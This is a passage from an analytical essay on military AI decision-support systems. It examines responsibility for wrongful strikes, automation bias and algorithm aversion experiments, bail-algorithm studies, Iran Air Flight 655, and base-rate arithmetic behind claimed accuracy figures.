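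A deeper objection is that armies depend on orders, which are supposed to relieve soldiers of deciding the whole question again. A gunner told to fire at certain coordinates does not weigh the interests of each person there, and the law expects him to refuse only if the order is plainly criminal. If that is acceptable, the duty of discretion can't rest on everyone up to the moment of firing. It might rest on the commander, who could then fulfil it before launching an autonomous weapon. A supporter of this duty can reply that the gunner is still able to stop if a school bus appears, but a duty to stop in such cases is much smaller than a duty to consider every case afresh.

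Lieblich cites an English case from 1971, *British Oxygen*, as an example of the rule that officials may not bind their own discretion in advance. A ministry had refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25, and British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The company lost, as the judges allowed the ministry to follow a fixed policy as long as it would still listen to anyone with something new to say.

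This version of the duty suits decision-support systems well. An army may treat a score of 85 as the point at which officers consider a strike, provided that they remain willing to consider evidence that the man is a teacher. If every score above 85 leads to a strike, the army has given up its discretion, whether software or clerks calculated the scores. The ministry could listen to British Oxygen, but the man in the house does not know that anyone is deciding about him, so somebody on the army's side has to look for the facts he would have raised.

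### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In his 2007 article "Killer Robots", the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. In his view, it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned of the risk, or if the machine had learned to act in ways they could not foresee. It would also be unfair to blame the commander, because her orders did not determine what the machine did, and pointless to blame the machine, because it can't suffer punishment. Other writers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a wrong for which no person can fairly be held responsible because a machine played a decisive part in it. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

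A commander who knowingly releases an unpredictable weapon is arguably to blame for taking the risk, much as the owner of a dangerous dog is to blame for letting it loose. The United States denies that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap and thinks they might improve accountability, because they could automatically log what happened. The logs would help only if people kept and read them, and the American investigation into the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi gives little reason to assume they would.

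When a machine only recommends a strike, the officer who approves it can answer for it, but she may be the wrong person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this problem a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article "Moral Crumple Zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human nearest to the failure absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them unprepared to take over.

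The idea applies when an operator receives blame out of proportion to the control she had. It does not excuse operators in general, since the pilots did make mistakes. An army can produce this result unintentionally if it keeps a human in the loop mainly to have someone to hold responsible, because it may then see little need to give her time, training or a realistic chance to refuse.

### One wrong approval

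Suppose the software gives a man a score of 90. The officer on duty has a drone over his house until morning. She reads his file for two minutes, sees that the phone linked to him was used to call known fighters, and approves a strike. The phone belongs to his brother, which a ten-minute check would have shown. The missile kills the man, who is a teacher, and two of his children. Her commander had set the threshold at 85 and expected each officer to review 60 names in an eight-hour shift, or eight minutes a name. The developer's tests had shown that the program often confuses people who share a phone.

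The officer probably failed to do everything feasible. Nothing required an answer within two minutes, and the drone could have kept watching while somebody checked the phone. Even if the quota left her no time for a ten-minute check on every name, she could have postponed this one. A reasonable commander would also have expected children to be in a family home at night, whatever the program estimated.

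Breaking the rule on precautions does not automatically make the officer a war criminal. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the crime of attacking civilians requires intent, which an honest mistake about who the man was would normally rule out. The Yugoslav tribunal held in Galić that recklessness could be enough but negligence could not. She might therefore be guilty if she knew that shared phones caused errors and did not care, but not if she was only careless.

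She could still face military discipline. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators found that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, considers this general kind of administrative accountability overlooked in the debate about autonomous weapons. It can address carelessness that criminal law does not cover, but it leaves the military to judge itself.

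The commander helped to plan the attack, so article 57 applies to him too. He chose the threshold, and his quota left too little time to check every name properly. Walker-Munro (2023) writes in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* that personnel must be able to take reasonable steps to validate what a system tells them before anyone issues an order. A log would record the officer's two minutes but not why she was hurrying. If investigators examined only the log, she would be in a moral crumple zone.

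He may also be liable for what his subordinates do. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is guilty if he knew or had reason to know that his subordinates were committing crimes and did not take feasible steps to stop or punish them. The doctrine fits this case badly because the software is not a subordinate, and if the officer was only negligent, she committed no war crime for which he could answer. Prosecutors would have a better case based on his own conduct. If he had learned from earlier reports that shared phones were getting civilians killed and kept the same quota, he was arguably more reckless than she was.

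The developer is harder to hold responsible. The law of war mainly binds the parties to a conflict, and a programmer would normally be complicit in a war crime only if she knowingly helped someone commit it. Victims could try to sue the company, but in the United States a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, protects military contractors from many claims about defective designs. The protection applies if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A company that hid its test results would lose this defence, but the victims might still lose the case. After an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the dead sued the government and companies that worked on the ship's Aegis combat system. An appeals court ruled against them in 1992, largely because American law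 bars claims that arise from combat.

Telling the army about the problem with shared phones would therefore protect the company and shift the question of responsibility to the people it warned. The ICRC recommends that developers record the limits of their tests and share them with users. It also wants governments to include decision-support systems in the legal reviews that the protocol requires for new weapons and methods of warfare. In this case, competent reviewers would have asked how many families in the city share a phone.

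A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not a court convicts anyone. *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* (Zigane, 2026) explains that AI does not change this, because soldiers are part of the state. It is harder to hold a state responsible for a strike by an armed group it supports. The International Court of Justice requires proof that the state directed or enforced the violations, and Zigane thinks opaque software makes this harder to prove. The Yugoslav tribunal accepted a looser test, which requires only overall control of the group.

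In this case the state would have to stop the practice and make amends because it failed to verify the target. The family would rarely find a court that could order the state to pay, but other states may also invoke its responsibility, since it owes compliance with the basic rules of humanitarian law to all of them. Zigane suggests that they could suspend arms exports or restrict access to the digital infrastructure behind military AI. A state that supplied the software may share responsibility if it knew about the violations and meant to help. Zigane thinks American aid to Israel seems to meet these conditions. That conclusion is contested, and the claim that Israel's use of AI made its attacks indiscriminate rests on +972 Magazine's account of Lavender, which the Israeli military disputes.

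But state responsibility does not cover every mistaken killing. Suppose the officer had checked who owned the phone, watched the house all night and found nothing to suggest a mistake, but the man was still a teacher. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) stresses that the law forbids making civilians the object of attack and carrying out indiscriminate attacks. Many lawyers would say that an officer who reasonably believes she is attacking a fighter does neither. On that view, nobody broke the law of war, and it does not require the state to compensate the family. The same would be true if a human informer had named the man. The software therefore did not create this gap, and requiring a human to decide would not close it.

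## Would people or machines make fewer wrongful decisions?

The most serious objection to the human-only position is that it forbids a machine's advice however accurate that advice is. If software is more accurate than people, an army that refuses to use it will kill or lock up people it would otherwise have left alone. A family whose father dies through a reasonable mistake gains little from knowing that a human made it, when a more accurate way of choosing targets might have kept him alive. A supporter of the position can deny that software is more accurate, or accept the extra deaths for the sake of a principle, as Heyns does for autonomous weapons.

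A fair comparison of people and machines has to count failures to stop dangerous people as well as attacks on civilians. An officer who wrongly clears a fighter may leave him free to kill others, and a board that releases a dangerous detainee takes the same risk. People will disagree about how to weigh the two kinds of error against each other.

### Arkin and the mop mistaken for a rifle

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known version of the objection in a 2010 article, "The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems". He was writing about armed robots rather than machines that advise people. He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about one in ten admitted hitting civilians or damaging their property without need, and fewer than half agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. Arkin argued that a robot would feel neither anger nor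 fear, and could hold its fire when a soldier would shoot to protect himself. He thought it could also combine information from more sensors than a person can follow. He expected robots to make mistakes, and claimed only that they could one day behave better than soldiers. He later supported a moratorium on such weapons until they did.

Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* calls this by far the most compelling case for moral gains from autonomous weapons. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that some people conclude from such arguments that restricting these weapons becomes ethically problematic if they would kill fewer innocent people. But Arkin's survey shows how badly some soldiers behave and is no evidence of how well a machine would do. It also concerns abuses that soldiers mostly commit face to face. An analyst at a headquarters is more likely to be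 tired, or too sure of what she expects to see, than enraged.

A defence from December 2025, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, relies on an invented example. Five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, are inside an enemy command centre in a city, and the attacker may lawfully accept up to 20 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill all the soldiers but only three to five of the civilians. It would attack those civilians because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The article concludes that the law would require the attacker to use the drone.

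The example shows that a machine that makes mistakes can still be the least harmful weapon available. But it doesn't compare a machine's judgement with a human's, because a person chose the command centre as the target in both versions. The campaign group Article 36 objects to arguments of this kind, saying that benefits in hypothetical scenarios should not outweigh the harm that civilians suffer in real wars. That harm alone can't settle the question either, since it doesn't show how many people the same armies would have killed without the software. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, is more hopeful. She thinks AI could help armed forces improve their record on civilian casualties, as long as humans remain accountable.

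### Bail decisions in New York

The best evidence that software can outdo people comes from civilian courts. After an arrest in New York City, a judge may have to decide whether the defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied more than half a million such decisions from 2008 to 2013. They trained a program on part of the records to predict which defendants would fail to return to court, using facts such as the current charge, earlier convictions and earlier missed hearings. Then they tested it on records they had not used for training.

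They estimated that if the program had chosen whom to jail, crime could have fallen by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means missing a court date, because New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the program rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed court.

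These figures come from simulations, and nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have come back to court. An army's records of its detainees have the same gap. A judge may have jailed a defendant because of something the records don't contain, such as how he behaved in the courtroom, and a program that uses only the records might rate him as safe when he is not.

To get around this, the researchers compared lenient judges with strict ones. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so both kinds of judge see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 83 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70. The program then picks the 13 riskiest of the lenient judge's 83 to jail. That leaves 70 free, the same number the strict judge released, and court records show how all of them behaved. If fewer of them missed court than of the strict judge's 70, the program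 chose better, which is what the study found.

This comparison can only test the effect of jailing more people. The main estimates also required the program to release some defendants whom judges had jailed, and Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that these defendants would behave like released defendants with similar records. They still found gains under less favourable assumptions.

Later work on the same courts supports the narrower claim that software should decide some cases and judges the rest. Courthouse News' *Can Algorithms Help Judges Make Decisions* reports on a study by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who estimates that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. He found that a program would improve on the judges if it replaced them only where they make such mistakes.

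Judges may predict badly partly because they seldom learn how their decisions turned out. Yale Scientific describes an experiment in which volunteers predicted whether offenders would commit new crimes. When the volunteers didn't learn whether they were right, they did substantially worse than an algorithm and kept overestimating how many people would commit violent crimes. With feedback, they adjusted their predictions. An officer who interns people gets even less feedback than a judge.

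An army's records of former detainees are much less reliable than court records, so the size of the gain in New York is weak evidence of the gain to expect in internment. But the study shows that experienced people who meet the person they are judging do not always judge better than a program that has only the file.

### Iran Air Flight 655

Supporters of using machines in war often cite the airliner that the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, 290 people died. The crew mistook the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Kahn and colleagues call this an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is right. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and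 that the crew rejected that identification.

The Department of Defense's official report, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), supports only part of that account. The ship's recordings show the plane climbing steadily to about 13,000 feet. In the last minute before the captain fired, a crew member repeatedly called out that it was descending towards the ship, though his own screen would have shown the opposite. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed this on without checking the screen in front of him. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced that an attack is coming distort the evidence to fit. Arkin later cited this disaster in arguing that robots could avoid that weakness. The investigating admiral concluded that if the captain had relied on the system's data alone, he might not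 have fired.

But Aegis did not identify the plane as an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that the Navy had never advertised the system as able to identify aircraft types. He also doubted that the altitude error was decisive. The plane had taken off from an airfield that the Iranian military also used, was flying towards the ship and did not answer warnings. Even without the mistaken report of an F-14, the crew would have continued to treat the plane as "unidentified assumed hostile".

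The equipment also contributed to the mistake. One console picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because the console kept receiving signals from near the airfield unless an operator manually moved its setting to follow the plane. The large displays could not show altitude. The captain had less than four minutes between first hearing of the threat and deciding to fire, and he was fighting a gun battle with Iranian boats throughout.

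Some people nearby judged the plane more accurately. An officer on the *Vincennes* jumped up and told the captain that it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain of the frigate *Sides* did not think it was a threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and was not emitting a fighter's radar signals.

The case is good evidence for showing officers accurate data in a form they can take in quickly, but weak evidence for letting software recommend targets. An altitude reading recommends nothing, so a supporter of the human-only position could welcome it. The recordings also mattered afterwards, because without them Crowe's first public account might have stood. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* recounts that he had told the public that Aegis tracked the plane descending at 7,500 feet.

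### What "90% accurate" can mean

No armed force has published a full account of how often its targeting software is wrong. The few public figures mostly come from officers who spoke to journalists. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. The software has probably improved since then, but a tank is also much easier to recognise than a fighter without a uniform. Officers who spoke to journalists about Lavender put its accuracy at about 90%.

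Such a figure means little until one knows what it is a percentage of. In an invented territory of 1,000,000 people, 1%, or 10,000, are fighters. This share is called the base rate. A program flags 90% of the fighters, or 9,000, and misses 1,000. It also flags some of the 990,000 civilians, and each of these is a false positive. The table shows the results at three false positive rates.

| Share of civilians wrongly flagged | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are right |
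|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 99,000 | 108,000 | 8% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 90% |

A salesman could truthfully say that all three programs detect fighters with 90% accuracy. An officer who acted on every flag from the first would attack 11 civilians for each fighter. The second classifies 98.9% of the population correctly, yet more than half of the people it flags are civilians. A program that flagged nobody would score slightly higher on that measure, at 99%, though it would find no fighters. Only the third is 90% accurate in the sense that nine out of ten people it flags are fighters, which appears to be what the officers meant about Lavender.

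The result also depends on where the army uses the program. In a besieged district of 10,000 people where 20% are fighters, the second program would flag 1,800 fighters and 80 civilians, so 96% of its flags would be right. An army that tested it there would be badly mistaken to expect the same result across the whole territory.

Independent evidence can greatly improve a poor list. If observers watched all 18,900 people the second program flagged, and confirmed 90% of the fighters and cleared 90% of the civilians, the list would contain 8,100 fighters and 990 civilians. Fighters would then make up 89% of the list instead of 48%, but the army would also have let 900 fighters go. Rereading the phone records would probably leave most of the 9,900 civilians on the list.

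The same arithmetic applies to human sources. Where fighters are rare, an informer may also name many civilians as suspects, but no informer can assess a million people.

### Why accuracy is hard to check

Measuring any of these rates requires knowing who really was a fighter, which researchers call ground truth. In the bail study, court records supplied it for everyone the judges released. In war, the man who could best explain what he was doing may be dead, and both his family and the army that killed him have an interest in how he is described. If the army leaves a flagged man alone, it may never learn whether he was a fighter. It can compare the flags with its analysts' opinions, but this measures only how often the program agrees with the analysts, including when they are wrong.

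Tests before a war give limited evidence of how a system will perform in one. Human Rights Watch points out that simulations and trials give a partial picture of how such systems fail, and that data from one conflict may be a poor test for another. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, adds that an advertised success rate can be misleading because some systems keep changing as they take in new data. Armed forces also often withhold the details that outsiders would need to check such rates.

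Responsible Statecraft calls for independent investigators with a right of access, as in civil aviation, and argues that states would welcome such monitoring if their systems were as precise as their makers claim. But even a state with a precise system could have reason to refuse, because an enemy could use details revealed by the monitoring to avoid detection. Still, an army that defends its software by saying it saves lives needs some evidence that it does, and secrecy leaves outsiders with only the army's word.

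There is little data on people's accuracy either. The estimates Heller cites measure the share of civilian deaths caused by misidentification, not how often people misidentify targets. An army might identify targets correctly 99 times out of 100, and those few errors might still cause most of the civilian deaths it inflicts. So for strikes, nobody outside the armed forces can now say whether people or software make fewer mistakes.

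### Fewer errors and more deaths

Even if software makes fewer mistakes per decision, it may cause more wrongful deaths because it lets an army make more decisions. Suppose analysts without software nominate 2,000 people in the invented territory and 40% of them are civilians. If the army kills everyone on the list, 800 civilians die. The best program in the table is wrong about 10% of the people it flags, but it flags 9,990, and 990 of them are civilians. The error rate falls by three quarters, yet almost a quarter more civilians die. When an army attacks five times as many people, its error rate has to fall to less than a fifth of what it was for fewer civilians to die.

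The increase could be much larger than that. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, imagines human staff who find 100 lawful targets a year and a system that finds 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. This would worry him even if every target were lawful, because lawful strikes also kill bystanders and destroy homes. An army that can find only 100 targets stays well below what the law permits, whether or not it wants to show restraint. He presents this as a theoretical argument that still needs empirical study.

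The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) suggests that AI in war may lead to more targets rather than greater accuracy. It notes that people can call a strike precise if it hits what the army aimed at, even if the army misidentified the target. It also cites reports of about 1,700 civilian deaths in the war against Iran as a reason to doubt claims of greater precision. The total is a strong reason to investigate, but it can't show whether the software made each attack more or less accurate. That would require knowing which deaths followed from the software's recommendations and how many people a campaign without it would have killed.

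When an army has a fixed task, such as destroying 300 rocket launchers, more accurate software means fewer wrongful deaths and does not lead to more attacks. Software might also let the army strike particular buildings instead of shelling a whole district. Shereshevsky leaves open whether, without these systems, states in bitter urban wars would destroy much less or would still attack as widely as their staff could manage.

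The number of beds and guards limits how many people an army can detain, at least for a while. The bail study's estimate of lower crime assumes that the city jails the same number of people as before, but an army with 9,990 names might build another camp and hold more people.

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany have proposed stricter limits for strikes that rely on decision-support systems. The law could presume such a strike unlawful if the expected civilian deaths exceed a fixed number, or allow it only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that people would disagree about which targets are high-value, and that the rule might tempt defenders to hide more of their forces among civilians. Relying on human judgement alone would also limit the number of targets, but it would mean giving up the software's warnings as well as its target lists.

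## Do people judge a machine's advice or only approve it?

An army can use both human judgement and a decision-support system, and the number of wrongful strikes and detentions depends on how well the two work together. Keeping the system's recommendations advisory protects people only if officers reject the bad ones, and officers also need to avoid rejecting too many good ones.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, leads to two kinds of error. An officer makes an error of commission if she orders a strike on a man because the software wrongly flagged him. She makes an error of omission if she bombs a clinic because the software gave no warning and she didn't check for herself. Algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency, might lead her to ignore a correct warning about the clinic.

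Following wrong advice isn't always a sign of bias. If a program is right 99 times out of 100 and an officer can't check its advice, she is unlucky rather than biased when she follows it the one time it is wrong. Experiments often count every acceptance of wrong advice as automation bias, so it matters what the participants could have checked.

### Cadets identifying aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had a guide to the shapes of the wings, wing tips and tails. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds the cadet then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change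 the answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in a 2022 survey.

The main results cover the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI recommended a wrong answer, cadets switched to it in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516) and the public in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). By the researchers' count, cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of trials in these rounds and the public in 45.1%, which is no real difference.

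The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because they are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of those. Kahn and colleagues also analysed only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it, and found that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

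The figures for rejecting correct advice are probably too high. If the advice was correct in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, 229 rejections would mean they turned down almost nine out of ten correct recommendations. More likely, the count includes trials where the cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers concede that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the software from the cadets' confidence in their first answers. This casts doubt on their finding that aversion was much more common than automation bias.

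Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested as when it said testing was still under way. The public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Caring about testing is sensible, but in this survey the label had no bearing on the quality of the advice, which was equally random in both cases. An army that certified bad software could therefore mislead the officers who pay attention to certification.

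Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain why the cadets did better, though they don't claim to have proved it. The cadets were also better at the task. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjusted figures allow for practice scores, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The two surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots became common in between. The participants were not in combat, and most of the cadets have yet to command anyone. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

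The 702 members of the public came from a larger study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI tend to overestimate it. But their measure also counts people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so it measures how much the advice swayed people rather than how often it misled them. The result is still a reason to doubt that a short introductory course would make officers more cautious. It might make them less cautious, although the study compared people with different backgrounds and didn't train anyone.

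### Random advice about whom to kill

Participants in another pair of experiments deferred to the machine much more often. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, simulated drone strikes with 135 students in a laboratory and 423 adults online. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each. A symbol on each picture marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One picture then returned without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot gave its own answer, which contradicted the participant's half the time, whether or not the participant was right. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

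To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage a drone strike does. The robot's introduction also included a warning that it could be wrong. When the robot contradicted them, the students still changed their answers in 58.3% of cases and the online participants in 67.3%. The students' accuracy fell from 72.1% on their first answers to 53.8% after the robot had contradicted them. The online participants' accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

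The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants who saw a humanlike robot with gestures and facial expressions changed their answers in 67.9% of cases, compared with 65.1% for those who saw a plain machine that answered in a text box. An ordinary computer screen might therefore be about as persuasive as a humanlike robot.

These rates are several times higher than those at West Point, probably partly because the cadets could check more. They could compare the wings in the picture with the guide, while the drone participants had only a fading memory, in which they were on average about 55% confident. The drone participants also never learned whether the robot had been right in earlier rounds, so it is understandable that they deferred to it. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task doesn't resemble real targeting and that someone should repeat the work with experts. But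 an officer who sees a score of 90 and has nothing to compare it with is in much the same position as their participants.

One reassuring result was that people were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than to change "enemy" to "civilian". Participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, were also wary of a machine's moral advice. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But a person can reject a machine's advice on whether killing is right and still trust it to identify the enemy. In targeting, identifying someone as an enemy often largely settles the decision to strike.

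### Experts with the evidence in front of them

Officers and analysts know their work better than students know drone warfare, so studies of medical specialists may be a closer guide. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

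The radiologists could check the suggestions against the X-ray and still made mistakes, so being able to check is not enough. Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced got more than half of those cases wrong. The run of ten right suggestions was meant to build trust, and good software would build it too. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. If an army improves its software, its officers may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes, though the army could still make fewer mistakes overall.

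Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found less harm and some benefit. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but about 7% of the time, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more common, and the experts relied more on the AI when short of time.

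Withdrawing faulty software may not immediately restore its users' judgement. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it. If the same happens to analysts, an army that drops a faulty targeting program would also have to retrain the people who used it.

### Judges who overrule the score

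Participants in these experiments mostly erred by accepting too much. American bail judges often reject a program's recommendation, and most of them are not good at choosing when. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region. A program scored each defendant's risk of missing court or committing a new crime and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. (The immigration officers whom Hausman studied did nearly the reverse.)

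A judge might override the program simply because she wants to release more people than it would, so the researchers compared each judge with the program at that judge's own release rate. Like the researchers in New York, they used the near-random assignment of cases to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nine judges in ten did worse than the program, and the rest beat it. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides no better than random.

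The better judges had about as many years of experience as the others, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made good use of facts the program ignored. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release. An officer reviewing detainees the morning after an attack on her base might react the same way.

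These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which rarely lasted as long as five minutes. The study therefore shows how well people judge from a file, and most targeting staff and many detention officers also work from files. Its findings give an army a reason to keep its best reviewers and limit the discretion of the others. But armies seldom have the records needed to identify which reviewers are best.

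Judges' decisions also depend on who will take the blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but misconduct by defendants hardly changed. In Kentucky, judges already saw a program's rating of each defendant as a low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law recommended releasing low and moderate risks without money bail. The scoring stayed the same, so judges learned nothing new about any defendant (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). Yet *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by the economist Alex Albright, found that such recommendations made lenient decisions 30 to 40% more common in borderline cases. She thinks this was because a judge who released someone could now share the blame with the legislature.

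Supporters of the human-only position can cite this result, because it suggests that a recommendation affects a decision even when it adds no information. It also strengthens the case for showing an officer the phone calls, or even the score, without recommending "strike" or "detain". In Kentucky the recommendation favoured leniency. One that favours detention could do more harm, because it would add to an officer's fear of being blamed for releasing someone.

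### When people and software do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The loss was clear in tasks that involved making a decision.

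Two tasks from one set of experiments show how this happens. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and people with the AI were right 69% of the time. They would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone, the AI was again right 73% of the time, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves over the machine.

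Human review is therefore most useful where the reviewers are good at the task without the software. An analyst who can recognise a tank herself is well placed to correct a program that looks for tanks. Hardly anyone can tell from a million people's phone records who is a fighter, so a reviewer is least likely to notice a mistake there, yet that is where armies most want help. These experiments measured only performance, so they can't settle whether an army should remove the human wherever the software is better. That also depends on the moral reasons for a human decision, and for strikes there is no public evidence of where the software is better.

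Most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the pooled results and found that only ten told participants, in at least some conditions, whether their answers had been right. When people received both this feedback and an explanation of the AI's advice, they and the AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone. When people received an explanation but no feedback, the pair clearly did worse than the better of the two alone. This is only a correlation, because none of the studies tested feedback by giving it to some participants and withholding it from others. If feedback does matter, detention offers more of it than killing does, since an investigator can still talk to a detainee.

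### One thousand recommendations

An invented example shows how much a reviewer can add. Software flags 1,000 people as fighters, but 100 of them are civilians. In practice the share of civilians could be far higher, as the base-rate example showed. A careful reviewer catches 40 of the 100 mistakes but also rejects 45 correct flags. A hurried reviewer, perhaps as rushed as some in Gaza reportedly were, catches 5 mistakes and rejects 9 correct flags. The table also includes an army with no review and a reviewer who rejects 100 names at random.

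| Review | Civilians cleared | Fighters cleared | Names approved | Civilians among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |
| Hurried | 5 | 9 | 986 | 95 (9.6%) |
| Careful | 40 | 45 | 915 | 60 (6.6%) |
| Random | 10 | 90 | 900 | 90 (10%) |

The hurried reviewer has changed almost nothing, though a human has approved every name. The careful reviewer spares 35 more civilians than the hurried one but also clears 36 more fighters. Whether that is worth it depends partly on what happens to the fighters who are cleared. If the army is deciding whom to kill, clearing a fighter may only mean that the army watches him for longer.

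The number of rejections doesn't reliably show how good the review is. The random reviewer rejects the most names but doesn't change the error rate. A perfect reviewer would approve 900 names, so even a 90% approval rate doesn't prove that officers are approving whatever they see. An outsider who knows only that the approval rate is 98.6% can't tell whether the officers are hurried or the software is excellent.

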